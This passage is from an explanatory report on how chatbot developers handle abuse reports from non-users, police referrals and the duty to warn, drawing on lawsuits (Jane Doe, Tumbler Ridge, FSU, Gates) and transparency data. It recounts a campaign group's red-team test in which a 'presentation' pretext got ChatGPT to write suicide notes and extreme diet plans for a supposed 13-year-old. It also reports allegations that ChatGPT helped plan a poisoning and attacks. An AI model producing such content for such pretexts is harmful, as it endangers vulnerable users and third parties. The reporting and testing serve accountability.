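OpenAI had already agreed to the suspension but objected to a court ordering it. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court found a restriction on access to internet platforms too broad, and argued that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose would also be too broad. The Volokh Conspiracy also sees a serious free speech problem with such an order, chiefly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. The post accepts that OpenAI was free to cut him off voluntarily. The constitutional problem therefore does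 not excuse OpenAI for leaving the account open in November, when no court was involved.

It is unclear what happened at the 6 May hearing, how OpenAI formally answered the complaint, or where the case stood in late 2026. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the same court had coordinated twelve other lawsuits over ChatGPT in February. Those plaintiffs allege psychological harm to themselves or their relatives, including through delusions that the chatbot reinforced. It is also unclear whether Doe's case has joined them. Her claim differs from theirs in that part of it concerns how a company handles an outsider's email.

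### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April "when it was first informed of the situation", in Bloomberg Government's paraphrase. That seems to conflict with the reply OpenAI's support desk sent Doe in November.

| Question | Doe's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn about the stalking? | 13 November 2025 at the latest, from her notice | 8 April 2026, if "the situation" means the stalking |
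| What did it do about her notice? | It sent one reply and took no action | In November it told her it was reviewing the information. Its reported statements since then do not cover the notice |
| Why did it restore the account in August? | A safety employee wrongly cleared a dangerous user | It had deactivated the account incorrectly |
| When did it suspend the account again? | After her lawyers demanded it. In her complaint of 9 April she said he still had access | 8 April |

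The disagreement in the last row may be trivial, because OpenAI could have suspended the account a day before its lawyers told Doe's. The disagreement in the first row matters much more. OpenAI may have used "the situation" to mean the man's imminent release, which it could hardly have known about earlier. Or the people who prepared the statement may not have known about the November email, which would suggest that the support desk had not passed it on. But if OpenAI meant that nobody had told it about the stalking before April, the emails in Doe's exhibits contradict that claim.

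### Where the report seems to have stopped

Doe got past the early stages where many non-users fail. She found a working address, OpenAI accepted her message as a victim, and she identified the account. Matching her report to the man's account probably wasn't the obstacle either. In April, OpenAI found and suspended the relevant accounts within about a day of hearing from her lawyers, who had identified the man. The lawyers may have given more detail than Doe did, but she had also supplied his name and email address.

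Doe wrote to both the trust and safety address and support, and support answered. It is unknown whether anyone in support passed her message to a person who could open the account. If someone did, that person may have seen the August flag and been deterred by the note that it was a mistake, or may never have seen the flag. Doe's lawyers count three warnings by November: the flag, the man's own emails and her notice. The warnings arrived by different routes, and quite possibly no single employee saw all three.

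A more charitable explanation is that a reviewer may have read the chats and decided that they broke no rule, or sent him a warning that Doe never heard about. OpenAI would not discuss enforcement, so it would have been silent in either case. Doe infers from his later messages that he kept his access, and her lawyers say the account was unrestricted until they intervened. This suggests that OpenAI did not ban him, but it could still have reviewed the chats. To find out, she needs OpenAI's internal records, because the chat logs contain only what he and ChatGPT wrote, not who read her email.

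Even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the case shows that a victim can name her stalker, give his email address, receive a sympathetic reply and still learn nothing about what the company decided. It doesn't show how often this happens, because victims whose stalkers lose their accounts after a report have little reason to sue. Under the privacy rule in OpenAI's reply, they might not even know that their reports had worked.

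Doe's complaint asks the court to make OpenAI promptly escalate and review credible reports of stalking, keep earlier safety flags on record, reverse those flags only with a documented justification, and undergo independent audits. If the court ordered all of this, the next victim's report would be more likely to reach someone who could act on it. But none of the permanent measures she lists would require OpenAI to tell that victim the outcome.

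## How often do chatbot companies act on reports?

OpenAI replied to Jane Doe once, and she says she heard nothing more. It is hard to know whether other people fare better, because chatbot companies publish very little about the reports they receive, though they publish a lot about the accounts they ban. The public evidence consists mainly of one small test by a campaign group and several sets of company figures, most of which don't measure what a non-user would want to know.

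### Twenty reports from a fictional 13-year-old

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) opened a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. The researchers used a virtual private network to place the account in Ireland. On 16 September they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When it did not readily comply, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. Its responses included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

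The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful responses through OpenAI's web form, one at a time, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports, and did not say which of the 20 it was answering.

CCDH's headline finding is that OpenAI failed to respond to 19 out of 20 reports. The count is accurate, but all 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so a reviewer may well have treated them as a single case and answered once. If so, OpenAI was slow and unhelpful, which is still a poor result for a report about a suicidal child, but it did not ignore 95% of the people who wrote to it.

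CCDH also counted emails, which are a poor measure of action. OpenAI could have passed the responses to the people who train the model without telling Mimi, and the one reply doesn't show that anyone took action.

Mimi was a user, and the conversations were in her own account, so she could tell OpenAI exactly where the problem was. Doe got her only reply within 29 hours, even though non-users like her can't do this and might be expected to do worse. The two cases also call for different remedies. In Mimi's case, OpenAI would have had to change how ChatGPT answers a child who asks about suicide, whereas Doe wanted it to act against a particular man.

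In a better test, researchers would act as both the user and the person harmed. One researcher would have a chatbot write a cruel "personality assessment" of a colleague and email it to her. She would report him truthfully, without logging in, and both would watch whether his account received a warning, a suspension or nothing. They could repeat the test with and without a link to the chat in the report.

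When CCDH published its results, the European Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). The Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

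### How to read the EU figures

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host content for users to publish how many notices they receive from users and trusted flaggers, according to the European Commission. OpenAI publishes its annual figures as spreadsheets, with notices in a tab named "4_notices". Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes how the company compiled the figures, and is worth reading before using them to judge how OpenAI treats stalking victims.

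The data cover ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and Sora 1, the older version of OpenAI's video generator. They cover only the EU, so they don't include Doe's email. The figures are still useful because the EU is a large market, where OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2026.

OpenAI defines a notice as a submission through the mechanism that Article 16 of the Act requires. If a European victim emails the support desk, as Doe did, the complaint may therefore not be counted. But the letter's comments on the notices tab refer to "external notices and user reports", so it is unclear whether the tab includes reports made with the thumbs-down button. If it does, users' complaints about their own chats could easily outnumber everything else.

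OpenAI sorts the notices by what the reporter alleged. If the woman with the fake psychological assessment reports it as a privacy violation and a reviewer decides it is harassment, OpenAI acts on the harassment but leaves her notice in the privacy row. The harassment row therefore shows how many people chose that label, which may be quite different from how many were harassed.

When a reviewer finds that the content breaks neither the law nor OpenAI's terms, the company closes the report without action. OpenAI does not explain in the letter how it counts reports that it could not trace to any conversation. For non-users, this matters more than anything else in the spreadsheet. If a company closes 80 of 100 reports, it may have read 80 chats and found them harmless, which would suggest that many reporters are mistaken, or it may have failed to find the chats, which would suggest that the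 form doesn't work for people without links.

The handling times also need careful reading, because OpenAI's figure for each broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, not weighted by the number of reports. If a category had 900 notices about insults, typically handled in 2 hours, 10 about impersonation handled in 40 hours, and 5 about stalking handled in 300 hours, the published figure would be 40 hours. Yet most of the 915 people would have waited about 2 hours, and those who reported stalking almost two weeks. The subcategory rows are more informative, though OpenAI gives no median for a category with only one notice. "0 Hours" means that the median was between 1 and 30 minutes.

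Nobody outside the company can check these times. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) makes this complaint about the social networks' reports under the same law. It adds that the published medians count time only from when somebody sends a notice, so they leave out the weeks when a victim didn't know the content existed or was still looking for the form.

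A short median response time doesn't prove a good outcome. TikTok assessed notices of illegal hate speech in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

OpenAI's total for actions taken on its own initiative is also higher than the number of abusers it removed from ChatGPT. The company counts warnings to users under "suspension", so some of the people counted there never lost access. When it takes several measures against one piece of content, it counts each one separately.

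None of this data separates reports by non-users from reports by users. The notices tab distinguishes trusted flaggers from everyone else, but it counts a stalking victim the same way as a user annoyed by his own chat. OpenAI could fix this by adding a question to its form that asks whether the reporter took part in the conversation.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The overview does not list those parts. Anthropic reasonably notes that the EU's templates do not always suit a service like Claude, because they suit services where people post things for others to see. If private chats fall outside the Act, the report's figures do not reflect how Anthropic handles reports about them.

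Other developers' reports are hard to line up with these two. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists separate EU reports for two versions of Copilot, which at least keeps chatbot notices apart from those about GitHub or Microsoft Forms. In June 2026, Mistral AI still described its 2025 report as "coming soon" on its page *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?*

### Bans and child-safety reports

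The companies also publish some worldwide figures voluntarily. Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). It doesn't break the bans down by reason or say how many began with a report from an outsider. The banned users may include people using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, as well as fraudsters and stalkers.

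Users banned by Anthropic can look up their rough chances of getting their accounts back, but people who report a user cannot look up the chances that the user will be banned. Banned users filed about 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans. That is roughly one for every ten appeals, up from about one in thirty in the previous half-year.

The most detailed figures concern child sexual abuse. American companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a national tip line. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to the tip line for January to June 2026. Anthropic gives 15,079 for the same period and explains how it found most of them:

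| How Anthropic found the material | Reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matching an image's digital fingerprint to known abuse material | 12,614 |
| A classifier that recognises new abuse images | 2,018 |
| Other reports, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Not in any listed group | 254 |

Neither page has a comparable line for harassment, stalking or threats. At best, these appear as rows in the EU spreadsheets, which cover only one region and use whatever label the reporter picked.

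Harassment statistics will always be rougher than those on child abuse material because harassment is harder to identify. A computer can match a known abuse image exactly, and the image is illegal whoever sends it. A paragraph about a woman's personality may be harassment, therapy homework or a scene from a novel, depending on who wrote it and where it went next. But the law probably explains more of the difference. Companies have to report child abuse material, so they must count it, but they have no similar duty to count stalking reports.

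Even the child-safety figures reveal little about whether companies act on reports from people. They count reports that the companies sent, and Anthropic's automated tools account for at least 97% of its total. Reports prompted by people, such as a mother who wrote to Anthropic about a man using Claude to groom her daughter, could make up at most the remaining 3%.

### What a regulator got by asking

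The Australian regulator, eSafety, obtained more useful numbers by requiring four makers of companion chatbots to answer its questions. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the companies' figures for how many reports from users and others worldwide they confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025, and how many people they had working on trust and safety at the end of that period.

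| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | Not mentioned in its terms | 47 | Not mentioned in its terms | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table gives the number of reports that each company accepted but not the number it received, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Character.AI's 5,333 confirmed reports could be out of 6,000, which would mean its users are good at spotting violations. They could also be out of 500,000, which would mean that either most reports were frivolous or the company missed many violations.

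A company's own rules also shape its statistics. Chub AI has no self-harm figure because its terms did not specifically mention self-harm, so a report about it could not count as a breach. Similarly, a developer that has no rule against impersonating a private person will have no confirmed breaches of that kind on its record.

Character.AI's 37 people included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The moderators confirmed about 58 reports a day, but nobody knows how many others they had to read. Nomi had seven employees in total and none dedicated to safety. Because the company was so small, a stalking victim who wrote to Nomi might have reached somebody with the power to act, but probably not somebody with experience of stalking.

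eSafety also asked what the companies did after users reported child abuse, self-harm or pornographic images. Character.AI and Chai answered that they removed the content and banned the account. This is a claim about policy, and eSafety does not report testing it. The questions were about protecting children, so they did not cover the harassment of adults. Even so, the exercise got results. Chai told the regulator that it had upgraded, or would upgrade, its system for user reports after receiving the notice.

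### A bot with a web page, and a chat without one

A case from 2024 shows why some reports are much easier to act on than others. That October, a Google alert led Drew Crecente to a Character.AI bot that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered by an ex-boyfriend in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had made the bot without asking the family. Crecente's brother Brian, a journalist, complained publicly on X, and Character.AI took the bot down.

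The Crecentes were not users at all, and their complaint quickly got the bot removed. Publicity surely helped, and most families do not have a journalist with a large following. The bot also had a public page that a search engine could find, Brian could link to, and the company could remove without opening anyone's conversations. The family could then check that it was gone.

Suppose a man gives an ordinary chatbot Jennifer's name and asks it to play her. He creates no page, so her father gets no alert. If the man later sends her father the transcript, her father is in no better position than the woman with the fake psychological assessment.

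OpenAI's EU report for 2024 listed eight kinds of action the company might take. Seven concerned shared chats, search results, custom GPTs or forum posts, and the eighth was closing an account for egregious or repeated violations. An automated system could also send users warnings. OpenAI's list of May 2026 includes warnings and account restrictions, but its other measures again apply to material that people share, publish or find through search.

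A single percentage for "reports acted on" could be misleading. A company might remove 95% of the public bots that people report but trace only 10% of the private chats. If it received 900 reports about public bots and 100 about private chats, it could truthfully say that it acts on 86.5% of reports.

Since 2024, outsiders have learned how many people Character.AI employs to deal with such problems. The company has also told eSafety that it introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and withdrew its chat service from Australians under 18. These changes protect young users but would not have helped the Crecentes. eSafety's categories do not include impersonation. A father who found a bot impersonating his child today would have a little more reason to think that somebody would read his message, but he would have no figure for how likely the company was to remove the bot.

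### The figures that would answer the question

Ordinary hosting companies already publish some of the figures readers would want. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, published a report for the second half of 2025 that gives how many notices of illegal content it received, how many led to action, whether it acted under its own guidelines or the law, and the median time in hours. The job is simpler for Tumblr because its posts have links. A chatbot developer would have to publish the following for each product and each half-year.

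1. How many reports came from users about their own chats, how many from non-users, and how many from organisations writing for somebody else. The count should include emails to support as well as forms.
2. What each report alleged and what the reviewer found, with separate categories for stalking and harassment, threats, intimate images, impersonation and false statements about a person.
3. How many reports came with a link, how many came without one, and in how many of each the company managed to find the conversation or account.
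4. How each report ended. "No violation found" and "could not find the content" need separate lines, and so do warnings, temporary suspensions, permanent bans and removed content.
5. How long a person waited for the first human review and for a decision. The slowest tenth matters as much as the median, and the company should count reports that are still open.
6. How many reporters learned the outcome, how many asked the company to reconsider, and how often it changed its mind.
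7. How many reported accounts drew another report after the company had closed the first one or restored the account.

The third and fourth items would be the most useful. Suppose that 1,000 non-users report harassment, and the company finds the account in 300 cases and acts in 240 of those. It could say it acted on 80% of the reports it traced, even though it took no action for 76% of the people who reported. The sensible response would be to improve the reporting form and the matching of reports to accounts, rather than to urge reviewers to take harassment more seriously. Without the figure of 300, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was failing to find accounts or failing to act once it had found them.

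Companies could object that publishing small numbers might identify a victim. If a developer reports one stalking case in Malta, the stalker may recognise himself. Publishing worldwide totals, or writing "fewer than ten", would remove most of this risk.

A company under pressure to show that it acts on a large share of reports may start banning people on thin evidence. It should therefore publish that share alongside the number of bans it later reversed. Anthropic already publishes the number of reversals for bans in general. Someone independent would still have to read a sample of the closed reports to check whether the company's decisions were right.

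## When does a company alert the police or the person in danger?

Closing a stalker's account does little to protect a woman if he knows where she lives. She may need the police to visit him, or a warning to sleep somewhere else that night. A developer that has read his chats could contact her, or it could make a police referral, which means reporting a user to law enforcement on its own initiative. OpenAI has published a process for police referrals, but no developer seems to have published a promise to warn the person a user is threatening.

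### From a flagged chat to the police

A case at OpenAI can go through five steps, according to the description that OpenAI published on 28 April 2026.

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, looking for signs of a policy violation.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.
3. If the user has done something that warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
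4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate in more depth and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

Most bans for violence stay between OpenAI and the user, so a ban is no sign that the police know anything.

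OpenAI announced an earlier version of this process in August 2025, in the middle of a long blog post about ChatGPT and mental health. The company said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). By April, OpenAI had changed "may refer" to "notify" and dropped the words "serious physical". Taken literally, both changes should lead to more referrals. OpenAI had also made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers can refer someone who never states a target, a method or a time.

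The August post made an exception for self-harm cases, which OpenAI said it was not referring to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. In April, OpenAI described steering such users towards crisis lines, professionals and people they trust.

OpenAI does not define "imminent" in either post. The Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend had set himself a deadline, but many stalkers never do. A reviewer may think a man who has frightened someone for seven months is a less urgent case than one who became furious that afternoon.

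OpenAI is hard to compare with other developers. On their reporting pages, none of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI appears to give a threshold for calling the police or to promise to warn the person in danger. Privacy policies commonly allow a company to disclose data to prevent serious harm, which permits a referral to the police but does not require one. In February 2026 the Canadian government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about how they escalate threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

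### Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government was asking because of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

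On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account and passed it to the police.

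Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February. BetaKit reported that ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the ministers that reviewers had considered a police referral in June but had not found credible and imminent planning "based on what we could see at that time".

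At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. She also promised better detection of banned users who come back and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds. She wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria some months earlier, and that it would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria.

That is easy to say about an account whose owner has since killed eight people. A fairer test would apply the new criteria to accounts whose owners' later actions the reviewers don't know. Solomon asked for something close to this in March. He wanted OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) each message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The number of decisions that changed would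 show how much difference the new criteria make.

People suing OpenAI over the shooting give a different account of the June decision. They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved.

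The remedy depends on who is right. If reviewers misjudged the chats, more flexible criteria might help. If they judged correctly and someone senior overruled them, OpenAI needs a better rule about who has the final say.

### Can a non-user's report start the process?

OpenAI's own detection started the process in both Tumbler Ridge and Florida. In its April description, every later step follows from a flag. OpenAI neither mentions nor rules out reports from outsiders, and someone who reviews reports could presumably pass a frightening case to the investigators.

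Even after a non-user reports a danger, OpenAI might not alert anyone, because its test is whether "conversations indicate" a risk. Suppose a man leaves death threats on a woman's voicemail but uses ChatGPT only to write essays about her character. A reviewer who reads only the chats will find no threat, while one who also hears the voicemail will see the essays as part of a campaign. OpenAI does not say whether its investigators weigh evidence from outside the chats. Jane Doe copied the San Francisco police into her report, in effect making the referral herself, but she could not attach the chats.

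The police or another law enforcement agency can make an emergency request to OpenAI for a user's data when someone may die or be seriously injured. Someone in immediate danger should call the police first, give them any email address or phone number the user might have registered with, and ask them to contact OpenAI. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It doesn't explain why it disclosed no data in response to the other nine. It may have found no matching account, or it may not have accepted that there was an emergency.

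The number rose to 28 between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI. Police requests for basic account information grew at about the same rate, from 224 to 620, so the number may have risen only because more police forces have learned that they can make requests.

None of these figures shows how often OpenAI refers its users to the police, because they count requests that come from the police, including emergency requests. The Florida man would appear in them only if detectives had also filed a request. O'Leary's letter committed OpenAI to work with the Canadian government on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but the company's transparency page gives no count of referrals for the first half of 2026.

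### Who hears about the danger

OpenAI's April description covers several people whom it might contact.

| Person | When OpenAI says it makes contact |
|---|---|
| The user | When it takes enforcement action, such as a ban |
| The police | When conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| A parent with a linked account | In rare cases, when a teenager shows possible signs of acute distress |
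| An adult user's trusted contact | When the user may need extra support (a feature due "soon" in April 2026) |
| The person threatened | No commitment |

The alerts to parents and trusted contacts are meant to help the user. A parent receives only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, and an adult user chooses the trusted contact. A stalker might name his brother, who could talk to him or do nothing. A man who has come to fear his mother is unlikely to name her, even if she is the person in danger.

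A developer has decent reasons to be cautious about warning a target. It may know her only as "my ex". A mistaken warning could terrify someone who is in no danger, and a correct one reveals what a user wrote in private. The police can check a threat before they contact anyone.

These reasons are weaker when the target has already written to the company. She has supplied an address, she knows who frightens her, and she has asked for help. The company could tell her to take the danger seriously and speak to the police without quoting the user's chats.

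### The duty to warn

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell a threatened person, or the authorities, about the threat. The best-known source for it is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was away for the summer, or her parents. Poddar killed her in October 1969, after she came home.

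American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. The court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

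The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had alerted the police, which OpenAI now says it does when a risk is imminent and credible. The court still allowed the victim's parents to pursue a claim against the therapists. A police referral may therefore not be enough where the duty to protect a potential victim applies.

It is unclear whether a therapist's duty applies to a chatbot developer. People confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI employs reviewers and consults behavioural experts to judge which users are dangerous. It may also be the only party that knows about a threat. But it has never met the user or agreed to treat him, and it has hundreds of millions of other users. A court that imposed a therapist's duty on OpenAI would have to explain why the duty doesn't also bind an email provider whose software scans for abuse.

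### OpenAI's answer in the Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI faced 37 claims over the shooting by September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia also sued on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

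OpenAI first asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts could hear them, since the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court could affect the outcome, because *Tarasoff* is a California precedent and does not bind Canadian judges.

In early December OpenAI told the court that it does not owe the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a "readily identifiable person", according to TechCrunch's account of the motion, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). EconoTimes reports that, by OpenAI's count, more than 10,000 messages did not refer to the school or any plaintiff, which supports this argument.

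California law gives some support to OpenAI's argument about identifiable victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's supreme court found no duty to warn when a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. But the plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI did not tell the police, who do not need a victim's name to visit a house. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's staff had recognised the danger. The argument would also help OpenAI much less in a case like Doe's, where the user had ChatGPT write reports about a named woman.

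OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help answer the claim that the chatbot encouraged her, but are less useful for judging whether OpenAI should have noticed her. OpenAI says she complained about ChatGPT's autumn 2025 updates after a run of cautious answers. It had closed her first account in June, so those answers presumably went to her second, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting.

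In April, Altman had apologised to the town in a letter to a local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). The apology is consistent with the motion, since a company can regret a decision that the law allowed. But it shows that a threatened person can't rely much on a voluntary policy, because she has no obvious way to enforce it.

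### Florida State University and the Gates suit

The lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the question of how much a developer could have known. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, says the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The man has pleaded not guilty.

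OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and was not legally obliged to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly objects that the questions did not obviously reveal murderous intent. This is fair for any single question, since a student who wants a quiet table might also ask when the union is busy. Joshi's case is stronger if the questions as a whole pointed towards an attack. She has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That argument answers a free speech defence but doesn't establish a duty to warn.

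James Gates, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 5 November 2026, was easier to identify as a possible victim. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. In September 2025, months after he suddenly fell ill, he found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, and a reminder to "clear all convos", according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. He went to the police, who charged his wife with attempted murder. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave the police information for their investigation.

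By Gates's own account, his wife told ChatGPT that she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, because her husband might feed it to her. To a reviewer, she could have been a would-be poisoner or a frightened woman, and if she was frightened, warning her husband would have been dangerous. A report from him, with a photograph of the note, would have given the reviewer something to compare with her story. The claims reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* are mainly about what ChatGPT told her, including an alleged "personalized plan" for the murder, and less about a failure to warn him.

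### Rulings and proposed laws

No reported ruling in these cases decides whether a chatbot developer has a duty to warn. The hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits is due on 11 February 2027. In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of the Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit, but the dispute was over whether the family could run two lawsuits at once, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

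One ruling may help victims get evidence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to give the province's government Van Rootselaar's chat history. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request to seal all the chats in the court filings, Bot Mutiny reports. She allowed redactions only for weapons instructions and references to third parties. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

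Legislators could create a duty without waiting for the courts. Solomon told BetaKit that he saw no conflict between compulsory reporting to the police and his preference for light regulation. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under the country's planned online harms law. If a law required companies to alert only the police, the target would still depend on the police to tell her. Such a law might also lead companies to report anything doubtful to protect themselves, which would make serious threats harder to spot.

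### The privacy objection

Many people objected when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI might report its users to the police. According to Al-Sibai, critics argued that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse, and that monitoring that begins with threats to others may expand under pressure from governments. They also warned that defence lawyers, who write about crimes as part of their work, could lose confidentiality, and that a malicious person could pose as somebody else and type threats to send police to that person's home.

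Critics also pointed out that Altman had called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But a therapist's confidentiality has an exception for serious danger, which *Tarasoff* made famous, so the comparison supports some referrals. It also suggests a high standard for them, since a therapist has usually met the patient, while a reviewer sees only text.

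A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* argued that a duty to warn would discourage dangerous people from seeking treatment. Chatbot users can leave even more easily than patients can. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar wrote that she would switch to another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If she had switched to a model running on her own computer, no company could have reported her.

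False alarms are a further problem when a company searches for attackers among all its users. Suppose 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack. If reviewers recognise 90 of them and wrongly refer one in 10,000 of the other users, the police would receive about 10,090 names, and fewer than one in a hundred would belong to an attacker. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real attackers.

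The calculation is different for users whom somebody has reported. If 1,000 people each reported a different user for threatening them, and 50 of those users were planning violence, the same reviewers would refer 45 of the 50 and almost nobody else. Real reviewers would make more mistakes, because some of the other 950 will have written ugly things and some of the reporters will be lying. Even so, a developer could set a lower threshold for these users than for the general public and still send the police to far fewer innocent people.

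## How can a company check a report without wronging the accused user?

A lower threshold for reported users is fair only if reviewers can find the right account and recognise a false report. Both are difficult when the reporter has never seen the chat. The woman who received the fake psychological assessment has a PDF, a name and an email address, and the company must first work out which user is her ex-partner.

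### Finding the account

A name is the weakest lead, because a company that acts on a name alone may punish a stranger who shares it. OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers who want a user's data that it may be unable to identify an account from only a name, phone number, street address or IP address (the number of an internet connection), and suggests supplying an email address. An email address is usually unique, but the ex-partner may have registered with a different one. A match also proves only that somebody opened an account with that address, not that the account was used to produce the PDF.

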